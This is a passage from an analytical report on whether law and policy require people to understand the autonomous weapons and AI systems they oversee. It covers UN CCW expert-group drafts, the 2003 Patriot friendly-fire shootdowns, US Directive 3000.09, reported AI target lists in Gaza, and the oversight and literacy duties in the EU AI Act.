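He was right about the difficulty, because a defence ministry can pay for tests, write a manual and run courses but cannot guarantee what a commander takes in. But the change is larger than he suggested. Suppose testers discover that the munition from the valley road mistakes lorries carrying pipes for rocket launchers, and the ministry prints this on page 40 of a manual that the commander never opens. The state has fallen short on the natural reading of the December draft, because the person using the weapon does not understand its limitations. It has still done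 what the paragraph recommends under the September wording, since the commander could have read about the problem in the manual.

States could instead have dealt with the difficulty by recommending that armed forces check what their people know, for example with an examination after training or a certificate that lapses when the software changes. Such checks would not guarantee understanding, but they would reveal some of the cases where it is missing. The chair's wording makes the duty possible to meet by shifting it from the user to the weapon and its documentation, much as Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only that overseers "are enabled" to understand. The advocacy group Article 36 had wanted users to understand their weapons and developers to make that possible, and the new wording covers only the developers' part.

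Other provisions still leave some need for actual understanding. If, as Pakistan described the draft, a person has to determine from an attack's anticipated effects that it will be lawful, that person must have formed some expectation of those effects. The drafts also continued to recommend training. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign that Article 36 helped to launch, told the group that the provisions on interfaces, instructions and training met users' need for an adequate functional understanding. It described such understanding as a core part of meaningful human control.

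The group finished its work in the early hours of 5 September. The chair had announced the evening before that he would stop the clock, a diplomatic practice that treats a meeting as still being in its final day, so the report counts as adopted on 4 September. He presented it to a preparatory committee the following week. In the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described a range of measures to reduce risk, all based on the requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances.

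The report kept the word "control", though perhaps in a weaker position. Human Rights Watch reads the report as affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But the chair and the Turkish delegate both seem to have said "control and human judgement", where "human" describes only the judgement. Türkiye also stated, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, that such references set no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant, direct human control. According to Human Rights Watch, references to ethical considerations and to design and development were also removed from the report. Removing design and development fits poorly with the phrase "can be understood", because whether people can understand a weapon depends heavily on how engineers design it.

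### Banning a weapon because nobody can foresee its effects

Under the prohibition in Box III.2, which became paragraph 32 in the 2026 drafts, a state that finds its people do not understand a weapon may not use it. The other provisions are much less strict, and the state should respond by testing the weapon further or training its people better.

The word "cannot" makes the prohibition depend on whether the munition's effects can be foreseen, whatever the commander herself knows. The commander who never opened the manual does not breach the prohibition, because anyone who reads the test results can foresee the effects. She may have failed in other duties, such as the duty to take precautions. But if the manufacturer installs new recognition software and the army sends the munition to the front before anyone has tested it, neither the commander nor the engineers can say what it will treat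 as a launcher. The prohibition then applies, however conscientious she is, until somebody has tested the munition.

The effects must also be limited. A user who knows that a munition will attack any warm engine within 40 kilometres for three days can anticipate its effects quite well, but has not limited them. A tight limit can sometimes make up for poor knowledge of the weapon. Even a badly understood munition can do little unexpected harm over a stretch of open sea that contains only an enemy warship. The draft judges the effects "in the circumstances of their use", so the same weapon may be lawful at sea and unlawful over the valley road.

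The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict, recommended a ban of this type in 2021. It urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It is concerned that the user of such a weapon starts a process and leaves the details to the machine. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

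The ICRC's 2021 formula goes further than paragraph 32 because it also calls for explanation. If a munition picks the wrong target once in 500 trials for reasons that nobody has found, its users can anticipate the error rate and plan for it, so paragraph 32 might permit its use. But they cannot explain the errors, so the ICRC's formula might forbid it. The stricter view is reasonable because an unexplained error rate holds only for conditions like those of the trials. However, a strict demand for explanation could rule out much of the image recognition that modern weapons rely on, so the formula's effect would depend on how "sufficiently" is interpreted.

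By August 2026 the ICRC was defending the chair's text as a minimum. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that paragraph 32 and the four properties together put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. It also proposes adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule that others may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The second rule would reduce how much a user has to know at the moment of the strike, because these objects remain military, unlike a bus that may carry soldiers one day and civilians the next. It would not help when the enemy moves a radar next to a school, because the radar is still a lawful target and striking it could harm civilians nearby.

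### Does existing law already forbid such weapons?

The United States called paragraph 32 unclear and said that it duplicated other parts of the text. It could work with the ideas of limiting and anticipating effects, but would not support a new prohibition on something that existing ones already cover. Israel, by contrast, objected that requiring effects to be foreseeable would add a new condition to the law. It noted that Article 51 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the source of the wording, concerns weapons whose effects an attacker cannot limit and does not mention anticipating them. On Israel's reading, the law requires attackers to make reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm to civilians, using the information reasonably available. Israel considered a separate foreseeability condition impossible to meet because unexpected things often happen in battle.

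The two objections cannot both be fully right, because a rule that only repeats the law does not add an impossible condition to it. Austria agreed that the paragraph restates existing law, and said it had long been in the text without challenge.

Israel seems right that "anticipated" adds something to Article 51. But the same protocol forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and nobody can apply that rule without some expectation of what the weapon will do. A careful commander would therefore already refuse to use a weapon whose effects she could not anticipate. The added word matters for a less careful commander, who might ask for test results on the new recognition software, learn that none exist, and attack anyway. She could plead that she relied on all the information reasonably available. Paragraph 32 would remove that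 defence, because it makes the absence of information a reason not to attack.

The claim that nobody could meet the condition looks exaggerated. An artillery crew anticipates the pattern of impacts, not where each shell will land, and the draft requires only as much anticipation as IHL does. If the worry is that the condition demands absolute foresight, the word "adequately", already in Box III.7B, would address it.

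The United States was concerned that restating a rule in different words can distort it. The ICRC and Ireland responded by pointing to the convention's amended protocol on mines, which repeats general rules of IHL and then adds specific restrictions, including technical requirements for the design of mines. The protocol's negotiators evidently saw no harm in doing both.

A more serious weakness is that each state would judge its own weapons. The group's text relies on national legal reviews, so the state that wants to use a weapon also decides whether anyone can anticipate its effects. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that nobody could have foreseen a strike, especially if the test results are secret. However, this is the only provision on understanding that a state can always obey. If nobody can learn enough to anticipate a weapon's effects, the state can comply by not using it.

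On the last afternoon, Türkiye still listed paragraph 32 among the paragraphs that use "must". It insisted that all of these paragraphs reflect existing obligations and bind each state only as far as its own treaties do. So even states that accepted paragraph 32 did not agree that it had changed anything.

### The decision of November 2026

The experts' report to the convention's Seventh Review Conference recommended that members endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Positions were already far apart in September. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and said that another mandate merely to deliberate would resolve nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating.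 Of these, 70 were members of the convention and so entitled to vote, which is a majority of the membership, but the consensus rule required more than a majority.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a pledge by members to hold further talks to develop new rules within two years, leaving open whether the rules would be binding. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. One diplomat who attended said that military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, but that one was still possible. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that another diplomat, from a country that supports new laws, called the result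 disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons yet requires anyone to understand them. Negotiators in the new talks can start from a text that calls for weapons people can understand, and they have until 2028 to decide whether commanders must understand them. In the meantime, armies will use such weapons under their own rules.

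## Patriot missiles in 2003, AI target lists since 2023, and United States weapons policy

The United States has had rules on autonomy in weapon systems since November 2012, when the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09. Nine years earlier, during the invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system had shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Investigators learned a good deal about what those crews could see and what they had not been told, so the two cases are a fair test of the directive's clauses on understanding.

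### Two aircraft shot down

The soldiers who fire Patriot missiles sit in a van with the controls. A computer tracks and classifies objects in the sky and, according to MIT Technology Review, displays the results as icons on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query and received no answer. The crew fired, and the pilot and navigator died instantly, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal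 Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

The Patriot computer had applied its criteria correctly when it classified the Tornado as a hostile missile. The criteria included flight path and no response to identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. They were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land also met them. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also concluded that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

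The British board estimated that the crew had about one minute. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led the Army's study of human factors in the two shootdowns, gives less than ten seconds. A minute is long enough for a crew to question a symbol, but ten seconds hardly is. The board's figure is probably better, because the board had witness statements from both countries and Hawley mentions his figure only in passing.

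The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was flying. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the IFF modes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Tornado's crew could follow the procedure for flying home without IFF only if they knew that theirs had failed. US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

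Commanders then told Patriot units to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This was supposed to allow a second look. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the precaution contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 and its pilot on 2 April. Radar interference had produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile, and the missile hit the F/A-18, which was nearby.

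The crew that fired on the Tornado misjudged an output of the system, while the tactical director in the other incident misjudged the effect of an order. The director either did not know or had forgotten that a launcher at "ready" would fire by itself. An Army board still recommended a formal reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

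### Knowledge that did not reach the crews

The Army's own tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that developers never fully fixed the problem and that the findings did not reach operator training or procedures. The commander in the valley road example never opened the manual that warned about pipe lorries on page 40, but Patriot crews apparently had no such warning to read. If Hawley is right, the Army would have failed to meet even the UN experts' weaker wording, which only requires a state to ensure that people can understand a weapon's limitations.

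Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". Army investigators criticised their training as "rote drills". According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened. The people responsible for the system assumed that operators would make up for its known classification errors. Nobody tested that assumption, and the Army had not told crews that the system made such errors.

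Hawley traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There were no friendly aircraft at that height, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted almost any risk of error. Engineers adapted Safeguard's logic for the Patriot, which works in crowded lower airspace. Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 working paper. A member of the team that investigated the shootdowns later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

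The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and the board thought a largely automatic system was poorly suited to those conditions.

With so much friendly traffic, even a tiny error rate was dangerous. If the computer had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been friendly aircraft. Of the 11 actual Patriot engagements by American units, two, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. An operator told only that the system was right 9,999 times in 10,000 would have trusted the symbol far too much. To judge an alarm, she also needed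 to know how many friendly aircraft were in the sky.

The board recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios that include surprises. The Army changed its training, and crews now learn to question the system's classifications. Hawley still doubts that training is enough. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, crews who had attended the planned training but not met its objectives shot down friendly aircraft in simulated battles. Similar errors still occurred in 2017 tests when events departed from the script. The general who commissioned Hawley's study described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising such a weapon.

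### Would Directive 3000.09 have saved the aircraft?

The Department of Defense reissued its policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the 2015 paper with the light bulb, was by then running the Pentagon office responsible for the policy. He told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. As in 2012, the central rule is that weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. American diplomats say that the appropriate level differs between systems, missions and even functions of one weapon, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

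Both shootdowns happened before the directive existed, so whether it would have prevented them is a matter of judgement. The table gives a judgement for each of the four main clauses.

| Clause | The Tornado | The F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Probably not, because the crew did decide to fire | Possibly, if "appropriate" meant a separate order to fire |
| Interface that trained operators can readily understand | Probably not, because the symbol was clear but wrong | Probably, if the display had warned that ready launchers would fire |
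| Realistic testing, repeated after changes | Only if someone had acted on the results | Possibly, if testers had reproduced the interference |
| Training in capabilities and limitations | Probably | Probably, if the director had remembered it |

The clause on human judgment offers little protection by itself. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado used their judgment, and firing was reasonable given the information they had. Hawley describes a similar older requirement, "positive human control", which Army officials were happy to treat as met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

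The directive's interface clause is more specific. It says displays should clearly indicate what operators need to do and what the system will do, which is what the tactical director got wrong. The clause would not have helped in the Tornado case, because it requires feedback on the system's status, not on how certain the target's identification is. A screen that added "could also be an aircraft coming in to land" might have made the crew hesitate, but the clause doesn't require such a warning. Elsewhere, the directive calls for technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can explain, which could mean engineers in an office rather than operators.

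The directive is thorough about testing. It requires testers to use realistic conditions, look for unanticipated behaviour, and test again when the software changes. But testers had already discovered that the Patriot misclassified tracks, and this did not help the crews. The F/A-18 case exposes a different gap. The standby procedure changed how soldiers used the system, and it was introduced within days in the middle of a war. The directive does require monitoring for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings, but probably nobody would have delayed a sensible-looking order for testing.

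Of the four, the training clause is the most demanding. The armed services must set up training and review it periodically to ensure that operators and commanders "understand the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions. This duty concerns what people actually understand, and the American delegation opposed duties of that kind in Geneva. A crew who knew that a descending aircraft could look like an anti-radiation missile, and that the symbol might change if they waited, would have had a reason to hold fire. Waiting would also have risked their lives, since a real missile would have destroyed the radar. Their knowledge could not have removed that risk, but they would have understood that it was much smaller than it looked.

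The services must also certify that they have trained their operators, but certification adds little unless the examiner checks the right thing. Before 2003, for example, Patriot crews earned their certification by performing drills well.

#### An exemption for systems like the Patriot

Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. At the second stage, the officials check that the interface is understandable and that operators and commanders are using adequate training. Operator-supervised defences are exempt if they protect bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and engage only "materiel targets" (equipment, not people). The Patriot seems to qualify for this exemption when it defends a base against missiles.

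The exemption from senior review is understandable, because there may be no time for anything slower and an incoming missile has nobody aboard. But it depends on the system identifying missiles correctly. In both 2003 cases, the computer misidentified the target, the Patriot crew believed they were shooting at a missile, and people died, three in all. Exempt weapons are still subject to the testing and training duties, but without the senior review, the Army is largely left to check its own compliance.

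#### The update ordered in 2026

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 "apparently" dropped the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The directive itself evidently survived, because President Trump ordered an update to it in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to finish the update and required yearly reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear from public reports whether the department met it.

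The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it when necessary. None of the four properties refers to understanding, although a separate paragraph orders a training curriculum on the capabilities and limitations of current AI. An update built only around the four properties could weaken the training clause without anyone openly deciding to. Congress may limit any such weakening. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee approved provisions in June that emphasise human judgment, while also urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

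### Approving targets from a machine's list

Patriot crews were defending themselves against apparent attacks, but software can also draw up lists of people to attack, with an officer approving each name. The best-known account concerns Lavender, a system that Israeli forces reportedly used in Gaza after October 2023. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

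According to these officers, the program learnt the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and then scored nearly everyone in Gaza on how closely they matched. At one point it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The Lieber Institute repeats the figures that attracted most attention: about 20 seconds of human review for each target, a 10 per cent error rate, and permission to kill up to 20 civilians in a strike on one low-ranking member.

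The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it is lawful. The two accounts still conflict, and the figures for review time and error are based on anonymous testimony.

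If the officers' account is right, the approvers knew roughly how often the machine was wrong. The 10 per cent error rate came from a check of several hundred names that staff made before the army allowed wide use of the list. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been wrongly marked, though not everyone on it was attacked. The approvers knew much less about why the machine had marked a particular person. The officers said that nobody required them to find out or to look at the underlying intelligence, and that they often checked only that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women members. That check would reveal a mistake if a militant's sister was using his phone, but not if his brother was.

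The way a screen presents such a figure can also affect the decision. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, points out that an operator told there is a 95 per cent chance that a target is an enemy may react differently from one told there is a 5 per cent chance that it is not, although the information is the same. An officer with 20 seconds to decide will probably not think of "90 per cent accurate" as one wrong person in every ten.

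American rules would be lenient toward a program like this. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that suggests or ranks targets counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator keeps control over choosing among them, and semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. If the program is software separate from any weapon, the directive may not apply to it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system. The training clause would then at least apply to the people who approve names. As things stand, an assurance that a human approved every target, whether in Gaza or in the 2026 war with Iran, does not establish what that human knew about how the software picked it.

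### When nobody knows the failure conditions

A person wrote the Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, so an engineer could read them and see that a fast aircraft descending towards an airfield with a failed IFF (identification friend or foe) system would match. Tests had also shown the problem. It was specific enough that an instructor could have explained it to a crew in an afternoon, though Hawley may be right that training would not have made the crews reliable.

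A learned classifier derives its criteria from examples, so an engineer has nothing comparable to read. Checking several hundred names gives an error rate, but it reveals when the classifier fails, such as when people have recently changed phones, only if enough of the mistakes have something visible in common. If a rule fails for a group of 50 people, the failure may not show up in the sample. Then no specialist knows about it, and no instructor can warn the approvers.

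Lavender fits this description only in part. Abraham's sources could name several kinds of people whom the program tended to mark wrongly, including police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a name with a militant. One source who had worked with the developers said the training data had included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom he did not regard as fighters. Specialists knew about these limitations, as they did about the Patriot's, and an army could have taught them to every approver. But a learned system differs from the Patriot in that nobody can say how much a list of its known limitations leaves out.

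Feedback on AI target lists is also much poorer than it was on the Patriot. The RAF soon knew that a Tornado was missing, and investigators could compare the Patriot's records with the aircraft's. After a strike on a man whom a program marked as a militant, there may be no one able or willing to find out whether he was one, and developers cannot learn from a mistake that nobody identifies. Even the 10 per cent figure depends on what counts as membership of an armed group, which the people who built the system reportedly disagreed about.

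An approver does not need to know when a classifier fails if she does not rely on it. If an analyst examines the intercepted calls and surveillance and concludes from them that a man is a fighter, the analyst has used the classifier only to decide where to look, and its unknown faults can do limited harm. The Israeli military says its rules require such an independent examination. Abraham's sources say that in practice they spent 20 seconds on each name. If they are right, the approvers relied on the classifier and needed knowledge of its faults that perhaps no one had.

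## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. The Act counts hiring software as high-risk, so Article 14 applies to software that draws up a shortlist for a recruiter. Like an officer approving names on a target list, though with far less at stake, the recruiter sees a name and a score and may not know when the software goes wrong.

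Suppose the recruiter's employer has bought a program that compares each CV with the job description and scores every applicant from 0 to 100. She sees only the applicants with the highest scores. The program's maker built it on another company's language model.

### Five things an overseer must be able to do

Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system in a way that gives overseers five abilities. The wording below comes from the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes.

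Point (a) requires that overseers be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor its operation, partly to notice malfunctions and unexpected behaviour. The recruiter might need to know that the program does well on engineering jobs but misreads CVs laid out in two columns. These are facts about the program's behaviour, so functional understanding is enough for this point.

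Under point (b), the overseer must be able to "remain aware" of the risk of automation bias in her own judgment. The provider can meet this requirement with warnings, training material and a display that does not present a score as a final decision.

Under Article 14(4)(c), the person overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly. For example, a score of 62 from a CV-screening system may measure how closely the wording of the CV resembles that of the advertisement, rather than a 62 per cent chance that the applicant would do the job well. A good applicant who describes the same work in different words would then score badly.

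Points (d) and (e) cover the overseer's powers. Under (d), she must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, or not use the system at all. Under (e), she must be able to intervene or halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. To use either power well, she needs to know what effects it will have. A recruiter, for example, needs to know whether moving one applicant onto the shortlist removes another, and whether pressing "stop" holds the remaining applications or comes after the program has already emailed the rejections.

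Article 14(4) does not list the effects of intervening among the things an overseer must be able to understand. The Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" in 2003 had the power to intervene but did not know what effect the order would have. Point (e) reduces the problem by requiring the system to stop "in a safe state", since an overseer needs to know less about a button that is always safe to press. Recital 73, which explains the article but is not binding, also partly fills the gap by recommending mechanisms that guide overseers on whether, when and how to intervene.

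### From "fully understand" to "properly understand"

The Commission's 2021 proposal was stricter. *Translational model for Human Oversight measures*, from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, reproduces the original wording of all five points.

| 2021 proposal | Adopted text | What the change removes |
|---|---|---|
| "fully understand" | "properly understand" | The demand for completeness |
| "the capacities and limitations" | "the relevant capacities and limitations" | Capacities that do not matter for the use in question |
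| "as appropriate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate" | Measures whose burden is out of proportion to the risk |
| Problems detected and addressed "as soon as possible" | "detecting and addressing" problems | The express demand for speed |
| Output interpreted in view of the system's characteristics and the available tools | Output interpreted in view of, "for example", the available tools | The express reference to the system's characteristics |

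Nobody could have met the proposal's requirement to "fully" understand a program built on a language model, because even developers do not know everything such a model can do. A provider who took the proposal literally could not have sold the CV program. "Properly," the word in the adopted text, seems to require only as much understanding as the overseer needs for the task. The drawback is that gaps in the provider's own knowledge matter less. No overseer could have fully understood a system with an undiscovered limitation, but the provider can now reply that a proper understanding covers only what competent testing would reveal.

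Even the word "fully" could be read leniently. The Berkman Klein Center's document on a Helsinki system that identifies students who may need extra support suggests putting "fully understand" into practice with counterfactual explanations. These describe what would have to change for a different result, such as fewer missed lessons. They do not require anyone to understand an algorithm, but each explains only one output, so a teacher could read a hundred of them without learning which students the system tends to overlook. The document also suggests that engineers describe what the system cannot do, and that teachers learn how to detect unexpected behaviour and what to use instead. These suggestions come closer to what point (a) requires.

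The word "relevant" is easier to defend. The recruiter doesn't need to know that the language model inside the CV program may be able to write sonnets. But the provider will usually decide what counts as relevant. A model may be able to guess an applicant's age from a graduation date or her ethnicity from her name, and a provider might leave this off a list of capacities because no one wants the program to do it. It is clearly relevant, though, because it can lead to discrimination, and Article 14 gives the protection of fundamental rights as one aim of oversight. Relevance is harder to settle for an AI agent that users can put to almost any task.

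The proposal already allowed for circumstances, so the word "proportionate" adds less than it appears to, but it does let a provider weigh the burden of a measure against the risk. The maker of the CV program could argue that a week-long course is too much for a firm that hires two people a year, but it could hardly argue the same about printing the error rates.

Article 14 provides no measure of an overseer's understanding. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when overseers understand a system's limitations well enough, or when they recognise automation bias. An inspector could partly test this by giving ten typical recruiters the instructions for a CV-scoring system and a set of CVs with known scoring errors, then counting how many errors they find. The AI Act does not prescribe such a test.

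The proposal and the adopted text both use the verb "enable", so Article 14 began with the weaker position that the UN experts reached only in September 2026.

### What the provider and the deployer owe

The provider's duty to inform is in Article 13. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for a high-risk system must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and deployers must be able to understand them. They have to state:

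- the system's purpose and the level of accuracy that tests have shown and users can expect;
- known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy, and known or foreseeable ones that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups of people;
- the oversight measures, the technical help for interpreting outputs, and the maintenance the system needs, including software updates.

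The instructions go to the deployer, here a company, and Article 13 does not require the company to pass them to the person overseeing the system. Much therefore depends on Article 26, which, as the European Commission publishes it, requires the deployer to use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support presumably includes time, so a recruiter with the right training but only 15 seconds per applicant would lack the necessary support.

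*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that firms asked about this duty tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show that the recruiter has authority, but not that she knows about the two-column CVs.

The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to consider that even correct use may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A deployer whose staff understand little about the system will seldom notice such a risk, and so will seldom have reason to suspend use. A court could close that loophole by asking what a competent overseer would have noticed. The general monitoring duty is easier for banks, which meet it by following the internal governance rules of financial services law, but they must still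 assign competent overseers.

#### Article 4 after the 2026 amendment

Article 4 has applied to every AI system, high-risk or not, since February 2025. It covers AI literacy, which is the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. The European Commission's *AI Literacy* summarises the original version as obliging providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff.

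The EU changed the literacy requirement in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, providers and deployers must take measures "to support the development" of literacy, but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The stated reason is the burden on companies, particularly small ones. The Council of the EU had at one point wanted governments and the Commission only to encourage companies to act, but the final text keeps a duty on the companies themselves.

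The old wording named a result, though nobody had defined "sufficient". An employer can now comply by offering a sensible course, even if its staff don't understand it. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that companies need no certificates or standardised training, though it advises them to keep records. It also warns that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. An employer whose staff lack this knowledge may therefore still have to pay under other law after an accident.

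#### Does anyone have to understand the system in fact?

No provision states that the overseer must understand the system. The closest is the deployer's duty to assign someone competent. If a recruiter has used an AI system for a year and cannot name one situation in which it fails, it is hard to argue that she is competent to oversee it. However, her employer would be the one in breach, for assigning her.

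A provider could make the duty stricter through its instructions, for example by requiring each overseer to pass a short test on the program's known faults before using it. An employer that skipped the test would then breach Article 26, which requires deployers to use the system as instructed. Deployers' freedom to organise their own staff probably would not excuse the employer, because that freedom is for carrying out the provider's oversight measures. Providers have little commercial reason to require a test, since customers may prefer a program without one.

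Article 86 also puts some indirect pressure on deployers. It gives people affected by certain high-risk systems the right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer that cannot explain a decision to a rejected applicant has a problem even if its staff training is well documented. But giving that explanation afterwards only requires understanding one decision, and a colleague of the overseer in the legal department could do it.

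The fines fall on companies, so the recruiter, as an employee, would not be fined under these provisions. A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the compliance site AI Act Pilot, and providers face the same ceiling.

Article 4 is not on the list of breaches that carry this ceiling, so penalties for poor literacy are mostly left to national law. Ropes & Gray's *Five Takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As* reports remarks on the old version by an Irish regulator, who expected authorities to treat such a failure as an aggravating or mitigating factor in other cases. Under the 2026 amendments, however, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it can impose fines up to the same ceiling for breaches of any applicable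 provision. It could therefore fine a language-model developer for neglecting Article 4 if the developer sells its own CV program. A firm that only builds on the developer's model answers to a national authority.

### Two people for each face match

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies a person at a distance by comparing their face or another bodily feature with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

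Most of Article 14 is about what people are able to do, but Article 14(5) requires two people to check a single output. They could do this well without knowing anything about the system's limits, because people can compare two photographs without the software. This makes the rule easier to enforce than Article 14(4)(a). According to Recital 73, the two people may come from different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic log of both checks can be sufficient. Such a log records that both people confirmed the match, but not how carefully they checked it.

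A second checker helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only one in 25. But software that searches a large database tends to make false matches between people who look alike, and both checkers see the same two similar faces under the same label. They will often make the same mistakes, so the share of false matches that both confirm will be somewhere between one in 25 and one in five.

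The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Article 26 still offers some protection. Police who run such software on recorded footage may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based on the output alone. A brief check by one officer might satisfy this requirement.

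### When the duties apply

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 without changing their wording.

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date, with no significant change in design afterwards | Never |
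| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

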